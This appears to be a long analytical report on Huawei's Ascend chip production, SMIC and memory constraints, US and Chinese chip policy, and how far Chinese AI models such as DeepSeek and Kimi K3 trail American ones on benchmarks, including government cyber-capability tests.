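SMIC's densest process in mass production, which it calls N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC reaches this density without EUV machines by repeating exposures, and the extra steps take time. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip needs about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three at TSMC for a similar process.

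Extra steps also add defects, which lower yields most for large dies. In the simplest model, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would have no defects, compared with 45% of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). Real yields are higher because a maker can switch off a damaged unit and sell the rest of the chip. SMIC does not publish its yield, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Ascend chips was close to 40%, about double that of a year earlier.

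Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason after losing access to a better factory. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls, and a teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. McGuire suspects that few or no 910Cs came from SMIC. If so, Huawei's 2025 output is weak evidence of what China can make alone, and 2026 is the first real test of that.

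There is less agreement on whether SMIC has enough capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At those rates, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But the same lines also make phone processors, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes other AI chip firms competing for that capacity. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei is building its own factories.

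Chinese foundries making older chips ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, selling mostly to Chinese customers. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds no comparable success in lithography or the most advanced chips. Shanghai Micro Electronics, the best-known Chinese lithography firm, was still promoting a "dry" machine in late 2026. Dry machines project light through air, while ASML's immersion machines project it through water, which lets them print finer lines.

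Huawei promises to double performance with each generation, which means a fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package, so a single fault can ruin more silicon. In the longer term, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack logic made on a far denser process.

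### The memory shortage

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a tighter limit on Ascend production than SMIC's capacity. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 control took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Memory bandwidth limits decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. The 950PR is for prefill and probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces in volume. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

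Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's production in 2026 follows the memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's output comes to 1.5 million chips. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an Nvidia H100 and a 910C as about 0.8, so the total equals roughly 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal about 23 million H100s, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's by this measure. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is 6%.

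The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain part. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the maker of the memory it was shipping. A shortage of ordinary memory raised CXMT's third-quarter revenue to more than seven times its level a year earlier. That revenue pays for expansion, but the strong market for ordinary memory may also make HBM, which is harder to produce, less attractive to the company.

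Estimates for 2025 differ even more. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that all of China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. Epoch AI later estimated the number at 800,000, which McGuire had used as a deliberately extreme assumption. Even with that assumption, McGuire found that Huawei produced about 5% of Nvidia's computing power, so the disagreement matters less for comparing Huawei with Nvidia than for judging whether Chinese buyers can find enough chips.

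Huawei's memory shortage should ease slowly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, counting only Huawei's Chinese-made supply. Nvidia also has 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Measured by memory bandwidth, the 2028 gap is 32 times. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

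### Clusters, and software to replace CUDA

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips in the same way across 16 racks, but at less than half the speed per chip. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems of the 910C generation, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be about 384,000 chips, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

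The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips, too many for equal links between all of them. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips and eight pods in the system. Data moving between pods uses shared links that can become congested. The speed Huawei advertises, one terabyte a second, is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly.

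Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They divide part of the network into many "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. With thousands of chips, each chip can hold fewer experts, and the messages between chips are tiny. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long. It does not publish measurements of the system's performance on other work.

How much of this hardware a developer can use depends on software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, includes thousands of finely tuned small programs, called kernels, for the operations that models perform. Researchers write most models in a higher-level tool that calls these kernels, so a team that moves to Ascend has to find or write equivalents in CANN, Huawei's platform. A missing or slow kernel can stop or slow the whole model. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not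 complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

CANN could improve the way CUDA did, with demanding customers finding faults for the supplier to fix. DeepSeek has been converting its libraries from CUDA to CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, and has released tools that help other developers use Ascend. Huawei's chip subsidiary claims that leading laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago, but Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it, which suggests otherwise.

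### Beijing's instruments

China's main source of public money for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It buys shares in companies such as SMIC, so the state can get its money back if they prosper. The first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, the second 204 billion in 2019 and the third 344 billion in 2024. The total is about 687 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. Local governments also run funds of their own. Since 2020 the central government has also exempted makers of chips at 28 nanometres or below from corporate income tax for up to ten years.

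Not all of the money has been well spent. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group favoured by the state, went through bankruptcy proceedings in 2021, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the Big Fund.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the policy. The Communist Party's proposals for it, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. The plan guides ministries, provinces and state banks, which write the programmes and make the loans.

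In February 2022 the Chinese government approved the last parts of its "East Data, West Computing" scheme, which directs data centres to eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Since an Ascend chip needs more electricity than an Nvidia chip for the same work, the discount offsets one of its main drawbacks.

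Chinese officials also pressed buyers to choose domestic suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Reuters also reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Neither instruction was published as a rule, so companies can negotiate exceptions and outsiders cannot easily measure compliance. These instructions can create customers for Huawei even when its chips are worse, but they do not solve its memory shortage.

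### Washington's instruments

US companies design the best AI chips, and the government wants more of them made domestically. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research, and it bars companies that take the money from substantially expanding advanced production in China for ten years. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35% in July 2025 while keeping the condition that construction start by the end of 2026.

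TSMC is the largest test of the policy. It announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and now plans to spend $265 billion (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). It plans ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre on the site (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, 2026). The first factory began volume production at 4 nanometres in late 2024 and was contributing to profits by July 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The second should start in the second half of 2027. Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth on 4 December 2026.

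Politicians of both parties claim credit for these plants. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, but the grants cover only 2.5% of the planned investment. The tax credit is worth far more, up to $35 billion on each $100 billion of qualifying spending. TSMC attributes its investment to demand from American customers. But it is also considering a $22.6 billion factory in Texas and has told officials that a local property tax cut would be a deciding factor, so subsidies still seem to affect where it builds.

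The Trump administration took a more direct approach with Intel, the only American company that makes leading-edge chips. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in unpaid grants and other promised funds into a stake of almost 10%, without a seat on the board. China's Big Fund has long taken similar stakes in chip companies. But the government's stake does not help Intel make better chips, and the company still has to win outside customers for its factories.

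The United States also uses tariffs as a threat. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced AI chips, exempting chips bound for American data centres. The same week, Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Washington agreed to let companies building factories there import set quantities of chips free of chip tariffs.

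The administration is also promoting American AI abroad. An order of July 2025 set up a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign governments packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with federal financing support. Huawei leads a similar campaign with Beijing's backing and has looked at Malaysia and Egypt, but Xu says the company cannot yet meet demand at home. In late 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI cluster outside China.

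| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main public money | About $100 billion in three national funds since 2014 | $39 billion for factories since 2022 |
| Tax support | Up to ten years free of income tax | 35% credit on factory investment |
| Pressure on companies | Buy Chinese chips and tools | Build in America or risk tariffs |
| Aim | Learn to make every part of the chain | Move existing skills onto American soil |
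| Result by December 2026 | Strong in older chips, 7-nanometre class at the front, little HBM | One advanced TSMC factory running, others under construction |

The two governments' spending is hard to compare because Chinese funds buy shares that may earn a return, while American grants and credits need not be repaid. Private spending is larger than either. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, more than half of what the Big Fund has ever raised. The United States also has an easier task because TSMC already knows how to make the chips. China has to pay firms to discover methods that foreign companies and governments refuse to share.

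### How much still depends on Taiwan

TSMC, which makes about nine in ten of the world's most advanced chips, produces nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'*. The nine-in-ten figure includes chips made in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is somewhat lower. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in the United States, and that the aim is to reach 40% and then 50%.

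The Arizona plants are reducing this dependence slowly. TSMC said in 2025, when its plan for the site was smaller, that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. The third factory, the first meant for such chips, is due to receive equipment in September 2027. If it then takes as long to start production as the second, Arizona will produce 2-nanometre chips from about the middle of 2028.

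TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so AI dies made in Phoenix currently have to cross the Pacific before they can be used. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore stop much of the American supply of AI chips even if the Arizona factories kept running. China has also depended on TSMC, which made dies for Huawei.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese substitution

Chinese state media claim that years of tightening US chip controls have sped up the country's effort to build an AI industry that needs far less American technology (Global Times, *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, 2026). The usual test of this claim is to look at what China was already doing before October 2022.

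China's push for self-reliance in chips predates the 2022 US export rule and so cannot have been a response to it. The 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans, which began in 2016 and 2021, made technological self-reliance a national priority, as Jin and colleagues note. The first two phases of the Big Fund had raised 343 billion yuan. Huawei had announced the first Ascend 910 in 2018, and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reached the market in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*.

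But October 2022 is too late a starting point for the test. The United States cut off ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, and the Big Fund's second phase followed five months later. Only the first phase, with 138.7 billion yuan, clearly came before any of these restrictions. The third phase raised about as much as the first two together. The controls probably explain part of that growth, though chip factories have also become more expensive and ChatGPT gave governments a reason to spend more.

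The effect on buyers is clearer. Chinese cloud companies used to prefer Nvidia, and Huang has put its former share of the Chinese market at 95%. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, officials in Beijing pushed companies to switch, according to ServerNews. Xu now tells buyers that Ascend is slower but its supply is guaranteed, an argument he could hardly make without the controls.

The US export controls seem to have sped up the purchase of Chinese chips but slowed China's progress in making better ones. SMIC reached 7 nanometres about three years after TSMC, and five years later it is still improving chips of roughly that class while TSMC makes 2-nanometre ones. Supporters of the controls can accept higher sales of Chinese chips as long as Chinese manufacturing stays behind. A Chinese breakthrough in high-bandwidth memory or lithography would weaken their case, because Huawei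 would already have the customers.

### Models trained on Chinese chips, and why 2027 matters

Many Chinese models run on domestic chips, but few have been trained on them. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend chips, and another with 718 billion weights on about 6,000. The speech-technology company iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, says it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware. China Telecom makes a similar claim about its TeleChat models. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator much smaller than its main language models, entirely on Ascend chips.

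Other developers mix suppliers. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, had used Chinese chips to train models at lower cost, while still using Nvidia chips for some work. All these accounts come from the developers or people close to them, and outsiders cannot check which chips were used. No model trained wholly on domestic chips is known to have led the Chinese field. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and its peers still relied largely on Nvidia for training and used Chinese chips more to run finished models. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate of that chip's production in 2026.

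Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 20,000 would have a failure about every two hours, and each failure can stop the run until the software restores a saved copy. Matching 20,000 H100s takes about 40,000 Ascend 950s, which would have a failure about every hour. Slow recovery or an unreliable network can therefore waste much of a cluster's time, even if every chip meets its specification.

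Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain such runs at close to Western performance. Huawei has moved the release of its 960DT training chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Its supply of foreign memory should have run out by then. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity to begin in 2027 and last until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

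Chinese developers are also losing some of the alternatives. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that the computing power available to them would grow in 2027 from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65% of it would be on American-designed chips, and nearly a third of the 2027 total would come from foreign cloud services, which Washington restricted in November 2026. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Ascend systems.

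Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be how well models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. He expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware to have a head start. He also expects the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones to widen in the near term, even as China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

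## From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3: how far Chinese models trail American ones

In December 2024 DeepSeek, then little known outside China, released a language model, V3. On 20 January 2025 it followed with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Investors had expected AI developers to need ever more of Nvidia's best chips, but DeepSeek said that V3's final training run had cost only $5.6 million, on Nvidia's H800s.

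### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Using all 671 billion weights for every token would have taken 18 times as many. V3's total is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which Washington's January 2025 rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

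A mixture of experts saves time only if the work is spread across the experts. If the software sends most tokens to a few of them, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven loads during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's software instead adds a small number to each expert's score when choosing experts for a token. After every training step, it lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

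A further saving came from working around the H800's slow link to other chips. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes software that sends data between chips while they calculate, so that they seldom have to wait. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. To make the finished model cheaper to run, DeepSeek shrank the data that a language model stores about every earlier token of a conversation. V3 stores a short list of numbers for each token and rebuilds the full data from it.

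None of this contradicts the general rule that better models need more compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate V3's training compute from the model's size and data. The result was 2.5 million chip-hours, close enough to the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported to make its figure believable.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, about 57 days on its 2,048 H800s, by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, the later training of R1 and the cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

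The fair comparison is therefore with what American companies spent to train a single model, which 80,000 Hours puts in the tens of millions of dollars. By that measure, V3 was several times cheaper. Comparing the figure with the billions those companies spend on data centres each year misleadingly suggests that V3 was a thousand times cheaper.

R1 was a second surprise because it came only four months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had kept its method private, but DeepSeek published both its method and its weights. DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, directly on top of V3's base model. The training program rewarded correct final answers, working code and output in a set format, and nobody wrote example solutions for the model to copy. R1-Zero could reason well, but its text was hard to read and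 mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

To make R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand conversational examples, then repeated the training with rule-based rewards. It then had the model produce many answers, kept the best, and trained on them together with ordinary material, about 800,000 samples in all, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of training rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

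DeepSeek R1 came close to the American frontier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives R1 about 139, compared with 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and 143 for its o1 of December 2024.

### Had the controls failed?

Critics of the export controls concluded from R1 that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come within months of the best American models despite them. They argued that the chip shortage had even helped DeepSeek by pushing its engineers to find more efficient methods.

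Supporters replied that the H800s dated from before the October 2023 rule, so the controls had not yet taken full effect. AI chips work for years, so a ban on new sales reduces the number in use only slowly. American companies were still installing much larger clusters and had not yet released the models they would train on them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this side some support when he told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

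If the supporters were right, the gap should have widened as American companies pulled ahead in compute. It did for a while, and by December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old, on Epoch AI's index. But in April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cut the gap to about five months. The leading American laboratories had roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rented abroad, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The Institute for Progress estimates that such an advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes half of the lost lead to Chinese developers' training on the outputs of American models, though other analysts give copying less weight.

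Both arguments look too simple so far. Chinese laboratories kept pace for longer than supporters of the controls implied they would, but they did so partly with American chips and models, which weakens the critics' claim that the controls made no difference.

### Kimi K3 at release and two months later

By 2026 DeepSeek was one of several strong Chinese developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. Since January 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have each at some point had the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch AI's index. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) joined them near the top in June 2026 with GLM-5.2.

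Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which combines benchmark results into an index, ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics accuse Moonshot of getting round American export controls to train the model.

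By mid-September Kimi K3 ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. K3 had not become worse, but a model's rank depends on how many models other companies release. A company can push a rival down two places by releasing two versions of one model. Rank also doesn't show how far ahead the higher-ranked models are.

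### The joint cyber evaluation

A week after K3's release, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University made up of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. According to TechInformed, it earns credit for progress through 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored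 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

The benchmark gives partial credit, so these percentages understate the gap in the most dangerous capabilities. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so K3's single success does not mean it could break into a well-run company.

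K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' scores. It rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way the institutes had to access K3 limited which tests they could run. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those safeguards, whereas K3's own did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal without special access, K3's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than the gap between 32% and 76%.

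### Why the measures disagree

Estimates range from a Chinese model ranking first to American models leading by most of a year. The table gives the newest result for each kind of measure.

| Measure | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, China against the US | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, open against closed | Best of each, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
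| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |
| User preference for web pages | Kimi K3 and its rivals, July 2026 | Kimi K3 first |
| Length of task | DeepSeek models of mid-2025 | Level with American models of late 2024 |
| UK cyber tests, open against closed | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3 and leading American models, July 2026 | 32.2% against 76.2% |

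The first two results come from Epoch AI, which measures the gap on a given day as the time since the best American score was last no more than one point above the current best Chinese score. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American score first exceeded that by more than a point on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its first day, and the gap grew daily until a better Chinese model appeared. Estimates made just after a Chinese release are lower than those made just before one. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the gap ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven.

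Small changes in how the gap is measured also change the estimate. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models averaged eight points behind closed ones on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months. But Epoch AI reports a gap of four months, because it counts an open model as caught up when the older closed model is not clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

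All these figures are based on public release dates. American laboratories often keep their strongest models private for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to eight or nine months, though that adjustment is the writer's judgement.

#### Public tests and private ones

Developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well. In April 2026 DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it and put it about eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure that it was running the model properly. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

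| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking problems) | 71% | 32% | 55% |

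V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the easier public tests but falls far behind on the harder and less familiar ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. Both models also get nearly everything right on the easy tests, so their scores there can't differ much.

CAISI combines the test results using a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On that scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

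The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which its developer placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that people in Silicon Valley praised it for matching Opus 4.8. CAISI found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI, an independent organization, arrives at similar figures.

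#### Percentages, points and preferences

Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These percentages depend on the difficulty of the tests. In CAISI's comparison, the same two models are 3% apart on one test and 55% apart on another, so a figure of 3% can be accurate and still be a poor measure of how far behind a Chinese developer is.

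In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28% below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, Tom's Hardware reported. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests, including one of how often a model invents facts, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Part of the drop since July therefore comes from changes to the index and part from new American models. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington restricts rented chips and American laboratories make their models harder to copy, but nobody has yet measured a gap that large on a general index this autumn.

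K3 came first at its release on the WebDev Arena, a preference ranking in which people compare web pages made by different models and vote for the one they like better. Such votes are good evidence of what customers will enjoy using but poor evidence of ability on hard problems, because most people ask for things that several models can already do and then choose by appearance.

Task-length estimates come closer to measuring how much work a model can do alone. METR, an American research organisation, estimates the longest task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In mid-2025 it judged DeepSeek's newest models to be about as capable as the best American ones of late 2024. That comparison is too old to show how capable K3 is, and the nearest substitute is the 20-hour network attack.

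UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, and one released nearly seven months before it on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. Researchers can measure a gap in months only once the trailing model has caught up, so they will not know how long the lead from those jumps lasts until a Chinese model matches them.

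#### Open against closed is a different comparison

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models, though readers often equate them. The two gaps are similar today because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, and Alibaba sells some of its strongest models only as an online service.

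Confusing the gap for Chinese models with the gap for open models can produce a false trend. Epoch AI put the gap at seven months for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025 and at four months for open models in early 2026. Comparing those two figures would suggest that China had nearly halved its gap, but the gap for open models had grown slightly, from an earlier average of three months. Open models did better than Chinese models in the early period partly because Meta, an American company, made many of the best open ones, and because Chinese developers did not match the original GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

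### Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

Publishing weights gives Chinese developers customers they could hardly reach otherwise. A foreign company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and adapt it without sending data to the developer, which cannot later change or withdraw the model. UK AISI lists these as benefits of any open-weight model, but they matter more when the developer is in Beijing and the customer does not want to send its files there. The customer also supplies the chips, which helps a developer that has too few.

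Releasing models openly reduces what developers can earn from them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports. Developers who think they can sell access have a reason to keep their models closed, and Alibaba has done so with its largest new model, Qwen 4.

American companies have adopted the free models. Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Polsia, a San Francisco startup that automates office tasks, moved most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. Its founder, Ben Cera, said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

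Cera's remark explains why wide use is weak evidence of a lead. He chose a model that was good enough and much cheaper. El Financiero also describes a test by Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI, in which seven models had to build an online coffee shop. Most produced a site that worked fully, but the cost varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Cost of building the site |
|---|---|---|
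| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
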